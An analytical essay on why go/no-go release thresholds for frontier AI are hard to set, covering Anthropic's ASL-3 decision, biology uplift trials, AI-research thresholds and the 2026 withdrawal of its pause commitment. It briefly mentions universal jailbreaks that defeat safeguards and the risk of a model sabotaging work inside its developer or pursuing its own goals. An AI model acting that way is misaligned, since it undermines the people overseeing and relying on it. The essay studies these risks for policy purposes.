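# Why go/no-go thresholds for deploying powerful AI systems are hard to specify in advance

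## What a release threshold has to settle

A go/no-go threshold is a condition, set in advance, that determines whether an organisation may release a system, may develop it further or must hold it back. Space agencies, nuclear regulators and clinical trial sponsors have used such conditions for decades. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also written them, mainly for biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. These harms are severe, mostly unprecedented and poorly measured, so it is hard to specify in advance how much danger is too much.

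One example of a threshold is a company's promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon unless specified safeguards are in place. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out misuse, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its voluntary policy on severe risks, contains a promise of this kind. Anthropic's early policies did too, and its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons.

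Two honest people could read the promise, look at the same model and disagree about whether the company may release it. They might disagree about how much help counts, who is a novice, what evidence would show that the model gives that help, or how good the safeguards have to be.

### The five parts of a threshold

A complete threshold has five parts. The measure is what the organisation tracks, and the level is how much of it is too much. The test is the procedure for establishing whether a system has crossed that level. The response is what must happen if it has, and the decider is the person or body that makes the ruling.

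OpenAI's measure is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Specialists call this uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. Uplift needs a baseline, and OpenAI chose unlimited access to the tools of 2021. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, Anthropic measured from 2023, while Microsoft compared each model with whatever was currently available, including models whose weights anyone can download. A fixed baseline gives a steady benchmark, but it can put a careful developer at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". If five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, the chance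 rises by ten points in total, but each assessment shows an increase of only two.

The threshold's level depends on the word "meaningful", which is very imprecise. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the policy, objected that a reader cannot tell whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Holden Karnofsky was more specific in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He described a malicious actor with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and took a "substantial chance" of success to mean, for instance, more than 10%. He left open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offered the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or at hundreds of billions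 of dollars in damage. The two figures for deaths differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

As for the test, everybody can describe the experiment that would come closest to settling the matter. Recruit determined people without expertise, give half of them the model and all of them basic equipment, tell them to build and release a weapon, and compare the two groups. Nobody can run it, for obvious reasons. The Carnegie Endowment primer lists the substitutes, from the costly to the cheap:

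- laboratory tasks that imitate the hard steps with a harmless pathogen;
- trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model, to learn where advice helps most;
- written questions in biology or chemistry.

Question-and-answer tests are strictly easier than coaching someone through making a weapon, so failing them is evidence that a model probably can't do that coaching and has not reached the threshold. Passing them doesn't establish that a model has reached it, because the tests only show that the model can answer questions.

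Test results also depend on how hard the testers tried. A model may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. AI Lab Watch replied that a release decision needs an upper bound, which means adding a safety buffer to the results, and that OpenAI doesn't mention one. Under OpenAI's rules, test scores inform the decision alongside "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so no score is decisive on its own.

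Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its safeguards have to meet a second threshold. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so someone must judge what is sufficient. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually ask first whether the model has the dangerous capability, then whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. The second question needs its own measure, level and test, and these are often vaguer than the ones for capability. AI Lab Watch complained that "sufficiently minimize" would fit any dangerous capability because it states no level of assurance.

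At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether a system meets the threshold for release. The person making that decision also runs the business that gains from a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision.

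The eight cases that follow come from AI companies, nuclear power, medicine, spaceflight and military aviation, and they differ mainly in which of these parts failed.

### Compute, capability and risk

Most AI thresholds use one of three measures. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain that the easier a measure is to quantify, the less directly it reflects harm.

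A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25. A developer can forecast the number before training starts, and an outsider can check it without knowing any biology. But compute matters only because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and it tracks capability only roughly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that better algorithms allow developers to build high-risk systems with less compute than expected. A compute threshold therefore misses some dangerous models that are small, and it also catches large models that are harmless. Both documents would use compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

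A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given size. In the form Koessler and colleagues give, the chance that criminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. This is the quantity people care about. It also puts different dangers into the same units, so a company would notice if it tolerated far more risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens. Aviation uses such a threshold in the United States, where guidance holds that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. But aviation has long records and well-understood ways of failing. AI has few past incidents to count, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might want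 to misuse them.

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Testers can at least try to observe that capability, but the risk of harm also depends on how many people want such a weapon and whether they have access to the model. It depends on outside safeguards too. Tight controls on the sale of synthetic DNA, for example, might stop a would-be attacker who has excellent advice. The same capability can therefore pose quite different risks in different years, even if the model hasn't changed.

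Koessler and colleagues propose combining risk and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and use that map to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Day-to-day decisions would be based on that capability level. The proposal is sensible, but it still depends on risk estimates that nobody yet trusts. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and recommend that for now risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. In practice, most companies have settled on capability thresholds.

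### If-then commitments

Companies usually attach their capability thresholds to an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated capability, the company will delay release or development until stated safeguards are in place. Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September, and OpenAI (2023) published its first version in December. Google DeepMind published a similar framework in 2024.

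Conditional promises were attractive partly for political reasons. People disagreed sharply about whether dangerous capabilities were close, and the Carnegie Endowment primer argues that a conditional promise suits both camps. Those who expect the danger soon get safeguards soon, while those who expect it late, or not at all, give up little beyond the cost of testing. Conditional promises also suited a technology that changed faster than its rules. Anthropic (2026) recalls that when it wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and the aim was to deal with risks that did not yet exist. Such promises work for a small number of discrete catastrophes that a company can try to prevent, but much less well for damage that builds up through many minor incidents.

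Release thresholds became something like an industry norm in May 2024, at the AI summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported sixteen signatories to the summit's pledge, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, to explain how it chose the thresholds, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels.

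The signatories did not agree on what the thresholds should be. The text allows each company to define them by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, so each company still had to fill in all five parts. Governments had not agreed on thresholds either. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. By mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, more than a dozen developers had published frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them.

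### Two errors and a break-even point

A threshold can lead a company to release a system it should have held back, or to hold back a system whose release would have done more good than harm. The second error is easy to overlook because nobody sees the lost benefits, such as medicines that researchers would have found with the system's help. A stricter threshold makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, so reducing both at once requires a better test.

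The simplest rule for balancing them compares expected harm with benefit. Write p for the probability that a release leads to the harm, H for the size of the harm and B for the benefit of the release, in the same units. Then release if

p × H < B.

The break-even probability is B divided by H. If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit, break-even is 0.1%, and a company that knew p would know whether to release the system. But suppose the best experts can say only that p is between 0.01% and 1%.

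| Probability of harm | Expected harm (benefit = 1) | Net result of release | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | +0.9 | go |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 | break-even |
| 1% | 10 | −9 | no-go |

The range does not settle the decision, and averaging over it does not help much. The average depends on how likely each value is, and evidence too weak to narrow the range is also too weak to establish that. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is about 0.5% and the decision is no-go. If nearly all the probability is at the bottom of the range, the average is below 0.1% and the decision is go.

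The third column offers an argument for caution, since a wrong go loses 9 units at the top of the range, while a wrong no-go loses 0.9 at the bottom. Koessler and colleagues favour a margin of safety for this reason, and a larger one where the harm is graver and harder to reverse. The argument is good, but a company that follows it strictly will hold back every model whose risk it cannot show to be under 0.1%, including harmless ones. The figure of 1,000 was also an assumption. If the true ratio of harm to benefit could be anything from 100 to 10,000, the break-even point could be anywhere from 1% to 0.01%, which is the full width of the experts' range. The benefit is no more certain than the harm, since much of what a model might contribute, to basic science for example, never appears in a company's revenue.

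### Why fix it beforehand

Even with so much uncertain, there are reasons to set a threshold before the model exists. By the time it does, the company has paid for the training, customers are waiting, a competitor may be about to release something similar, and the people deciding have a stake in the outcome. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit set in advance removes that option. Waiting can also delay safeguards, and strong ones can take so long to build that a company that starts only when the danger is plain will be too late. Published thresholds also give outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

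Even when the permitted level of risk is fixed, a developer under pressure to release can pass most easily by producing a low risk estimate, and an uncertain method leaves plenty of room for one. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using outside assessors, or splitting the estimate so that each assessor judges only one step on the way to harm. The same problem arises with a loosely defined test, or a required response described only as "sufficient", because people will argue later over whatever the threshold left open.

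People write a threshold before anyone has seen the system it will govern, when they know least about it. In February 2026, after more than two years of working with its own thresholds, Anthropic reported that pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated.

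## Anthropic's capability thresholds and the tests that could not settle them

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how strictly to safeguard Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, before releasing it. Its policy tied each capability threshold to a numbered set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Every earlier model had run under ASL-2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 called for defences that could withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Billy Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* described the launch as the policy's first real test.

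### The biological weapons threshold

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model crosses the threshold when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic background, but the threshold does not quantify "significantly". The company concentrated on biology, where a pandemic could do the most damage.

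Anthropic explained at the launch that the rule required the stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anyone who wanted to release a model under the weaker safeguards therefore had the burden of proof, and testing mainly had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

An easy test that a model fails is enough to show that the model has not crossed a capability threshold. Showing that it has crossed one takes consistent success on realistic work, which usually means a trial with people. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, the account of testing published with the model, states that most of the tests could only rule a model out.

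"Sufficiently far" also implies a margin. The first version of the policy set it at a sixfold increase in scale, but in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were never designed to establish that margin. Its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence, so it had relied on rough predictions and observations of earlier models.

### From quizzes to a trial with people

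The easiest tests to run were written questions. One set, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, covers virology and includes images. Experts average 22.1% on it, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had already beaten that score. The test was therefore saturated, meaning that models scored too well for it to rule anything out. Deloitte's biosecurity staff wrote another set of 33 questions about biological weapons, with the threshold set at matching or beating experts on 27. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic considered the hand grading unreliable.

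The next tests used longer tasks, in which the model worked as an agent with software tools to design a virus-related workflow and write the laboratory protocols for it. A score below 50% would rule out the model having crossed the threshold, a score above 80% would count as evidence that it had, and anything in between would call for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

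Anthropic also used red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker. Deloitte staff probed the model over three days, with and without its safeguards, and wrote a report instead of applying a cut-off. They found substantially more risk at certain steps in developing a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

None of this measured uplift directly. Anthropic's red team argued that a useful test had to involve real people and compare the model with the easiest alternative, the internet. For Opus 4, the company hired outside participants in groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's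 comparison of seven developers, listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
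|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons questions (of 33) | 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology task 1 | under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |
| Plan-writing trial | up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more significant added risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |

The measured uplift of 2.53 times was below the 2.8 cut-off, which read literally cleared Opus 4, but Anthropic rightly judged the result too close to rule the threshold out. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the control group's true figure were 38% and the Opus group's 50%, the uplift would be 1.3 times; at 12% and 76% it would be 6.3. Taking both margins at their extremes exaggerates the spread, but groups of eight to ten people are too small to distinguish 2.5 from 2.8. No plan could have reached the upper cut-off of five times the control group's score, because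 that group scored 25% and five times that is 125%.

The role of judgement is clearer in the case of Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released alongside Opus 4. It scored in the middle band on both virology tasks, where the cut-offs were inconclusive. Anthropic released it under ASL-2 because the red-teamers and the trial had found much less to worry about, although the trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. The cut-offs helped Anthropic see where to look harder, but they didn't settle the decision for either model.

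### Applying ASL-3 without a finding

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed those protections. It cited the model's clear improvement over Sonnet 3.7 and reports from some outside testers that Opus 4 behaved differently in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the model and might return it to ASL-2 if it found that ASL-3 was unnecessary.

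The decision was easier because Anthropic had begun preparing earlier. Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on the weapons-related tasks, so the company decided to put the stronger protections on its next leading model whether or not testing had proved them necessary. The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. They used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate questions, but these drawbacks were small compared with holding back the model.

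### Why the laboratory trial did not settle it

Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low. But passing the tests wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity".

Specialists disagreed about how to read the same kind of evidence. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards a weapon. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether the tests behind the ASL-3 decision measured the danger at all. One reason for doubt is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and rarely write down. Anthropic itself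 was unsure how much of a barrier the need for this knowledge was.

Anthropic had supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people handle real cells and chemicals. It did not name the trial, but the description fits an experiment that the research group Active Site ran in summer 2025, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

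Over eight weeks, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They began with accurate pipetting, and the core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a standard laboratory virus. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models, but no protocols or help from staff. The graders did not know who had used a model.

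Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished all three core tasks. These figures show no sign of uplift, but too few people finished to rule it out. The researchers had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

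The partial results, however, leaned in the model group's favor. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants struggled to get accurate DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

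In computer-based tests, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. A company would see large uplift if it relied on this experiment, but little or none if it relied on the laboratory study. The laboratory study is closer to the threat, though it also left out steps a real attacker would face, such as buying materials and setting up the space.

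The trial arguably cleared the models it tested, since the top of its plausible range, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable. But the two numbers are only loosely comparable, because 2.62 concerns success at a bench task and 2.8 concerns a score for a written plan. Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since more practised users might get more out of the same models.

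Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to a post by one of its organisers (METR, 2026). The last session took place in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it.

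METR's post suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies apply to each model in between. If a trial showed that the quick tests had been too reassuring, the company would tighten its safeguards. That seems workable for a model that stays on the company's servers, but it would not help with one whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

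Even a clear result would need interpreting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Someone would still have to decide whether a doubling is tolerable, which depends on how likely such an outbreak was to begin with.

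### Judging whether AI can automate AI research

Anthropic's other troublesome threshold concerned models that can do AI research. The company worried that such models could speed up AI progress so much that its methods of assessing risk could not keep up. In 2025 the threshold, labelled AI R&D-4, was whether a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. If a model crossed it, the company had to apply ASL-3 security and write a case identifying the main dangers from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

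Anthropic could still use some benchmarks to assess Opus 4. It had committed to treating a score below 0.6 on a set of scaled-down research projects as ruling out the threshold, and Opus 4 scored 0.355. The older Sonnet 3.7 had scored higher, at 0.440, perhaps because Anthropic had tuned the prompts for it. Other tests were becoming less useful. In one, the model had to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file. This task belonged to a lower checkpoint, for software work that takes a person two to eight hours, and the limit was success in 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, about 33%, and Anthropic stopped using the task to rule anything out.

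Anthropic also asked four of its staff to each spend more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own research and then say whether it could completely replace a junior researcher. The company would rule the threshold out if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. None of the four said yes, which was useful supporting evidence alongside the benchmark scores.

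METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that, nine months later, models had saturated most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

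METR (2026) reviewed the original version of Anthropic's argument as an outside assessor, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR further objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could replace anyone.

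METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research provided further evidence after the release. That evidence supports the release in hindsight, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided.

Anthropic then changed the threshold. Under the February 2026 policy, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Researchers who work twice as fast may not double the rate of progress, because they may still have to wait for computing power. The new measure is closer to what Anthropic fears,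 but it is harder to test before a release, because a rate of progress can be measured only over time and has many causes besides the latest model.

In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) reported that a new company risk report still held that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, though with less confidence than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported signs that models were accelerating research. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), highlighted the company's scores for how well models could stand in for its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. The increase for Model 2 looks important, but nobody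 has shown what score would correspond to a doubling of progress.

### Acting on doubt

The defence of what Anthropic did in May 2025 is that a cautious rule should impose safeguards when the evidence is inconclusive, because waiting for proof means leaving a possibly dangerous model unguarded. METR's post on the laboratory trial adds that a company that uses its classifiers early can find their faults and block fewer harmless questions.

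Safeguards adopted this way still have to work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that the company disclosed in August 2026. An automated search of those chats flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that other lapses it did not know about had become more likely.

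The objection to acting on doubt is that doubt does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could show other companies and governments evidence of danger and ask them to act too. Being unable to rule out danger is a poor basis for that request, and Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case". OpenAI had reached a similar "cannot rule out" finding about cyberattacks earlier that month.

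The objection is stronger for governments than for companies. Some developers adopted similar bioweapon classifiers without proof that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Governments had their own reasons for moving slowly, and Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth. Clearer test results might not have made governments move faster.

A threshold also stops distinguishing one model from the next when nobody can rule out that a model has crossed it. In July 2026, more than a year after the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic still wrote that it would "treat" Opus 5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons, and it applied ASL-3 again. For known weapons, the stricter safeguards had become standard for leading models. That is probably the right outcome, but it no longer depends on the test results.

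Anthropic could tolerate doubt here because it could meet ASL-3 on its own and at what it called reasonable cost. It could also tolerate doubt about the research threshold. For Opus 4.6, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the written case it would have had to make if the model had crossed that threshold. At higher levels, one company might be unable to build the safeguards alone, and a rule that required them whenever a model might have crossed a threshold could stop the company's work altogether. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in the same month that it described the zone of ambiguity.

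## Anthropic's commitment to pause, from 2023 to 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment that it had made in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 19 September 2023. The company had committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build bigger models outpaced its ability to meet the corresponding safety requirements. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were vague and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that they were "very clear". Hubinger had a point about the conditions for pausing, but the policy was much vaguer about when Anthropic could resume.

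### Safeguards nobody had written

Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail in 2023. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, as it later explained, it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It planned to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.

Anthropic expected that some of the later safeguards might have to withstand attacks by governments, which one company could probably not manage alone. It hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help. In the meantime, if a model had needed ASL-4, Anthropic could have kept its commitment either by pausing or by writing the ASL-4 requirements with the model already trained and customers waiting.

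The promise also had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, traces it through the policy's versions. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, widened it so that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

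Other parts of the policy became more flexible at the same time. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company originally treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as a trigger for ASL-3. From version 2.0, this ability was only a checkpoint that called for more testing, because Anthropic no longer believed it required the stricter safeguards at the level first chosen. The company also stopped fixing its tests in advance, since the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one.

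Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, dropped the promise to define the tests for each level ahead of time. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards. It moved to ASL-3 less than two months later, when ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

### The amendment of May 2025

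Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It changed one footnote, which specified the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing a model's weights. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a government or under its pressure. The new text excluded every state-compromised insider and every sophisticated insider, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee who decided on their own to steal the weights.

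Anthropic defended the change by pointing to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. For biological weapons, it worried most about many people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats the safeguards generally, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so Anthropic believed they added little to the risk. For the threshold on automating AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the model inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

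Anthropic published this argument about insiders with the new text. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable in October 2024, when the company last revised the standard, and Anthropic made it only when it would soon have had to comply. An outsider could not tell whether the company had reconsidered the danger or had found the old standard too hard to meet. Mowshowitz complained more generally that the policy's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient", and thought it much better to abandon a commitment openly than to change the policy quietly just before a release.

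The amendment was small, and ASL-3 still had to withstand sophisticated attackers from outside the company. But it showed that if safeguards fell short of the requirements, Anthropic could keep its commitment to pause by revising the requirements, as well as by delaying the model or improving the safeguards. Its policy allowed all three.

### Three reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

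Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, as the tests near the biological threshold had shown. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to put in place the safeguards that the policy envisaged for higher levels. Anthropic's example was SL5, the highest standard in a scheme by the research institute RAND for protecting model weights. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND had judged it "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

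Ambiguity alone is a weak reason for dropping the commitment to pause, since Anthropic handled it in May 2025 by applying ASL-3 anyway. It is a much stronger reason when combined with the other two, because a company that could not build the required safeguards would have to stop work based on evidence that convinces neither its competitors nor any government.

The RAND example is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. For its most demanding thresholds, the new policy recommends security "roughly in line with" SL4, one level below the standard that RAND thought impossible. SL4 is meant to stop theft by states and is hard to achieve, but Anthropic offered no comparable evidence that achieving it was impossible.

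In the new policy, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but withdrew its promise to pause because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

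Anthropic also considered keeping the old structure and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That was to its credit, since outsiders would have been much less likely to notice a weak definition than a withdrawn promise.

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are nearly the same for known chemical and biological weapons, and the company says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. They differ greatly for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Anthropic recommends that all developers of such AI make a "strong argument" that neither their own staff nor even state-backed attackers could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do security research,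 keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, check its models' behaviour and publish reports. It says it cannot, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

Williams and Freund note that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and adds stricter ones if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

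Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Missing one would embarrass Anthropic but would not delay a model. Some goals have been fairly concrete, such as building a method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for discovering them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this on 6 October 2026, ahead of a target date of 1 January 2027. Another goal was merely to launch ambitious security projects, which the company had done by April.

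Every three to six months the company must also publish a Risk Report covering its public models and certain internal ones. In it, the company must explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the remaining risk, and disclose if the absolute risk is significant. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve it.

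These reports require outside review only if they cover a "highly capable" model (one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research) and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They have 30 days to comment publicly.

Delay survives in the policy only as a commitment that depends on competitors:

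| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay work until its own protections are at least as good |
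| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

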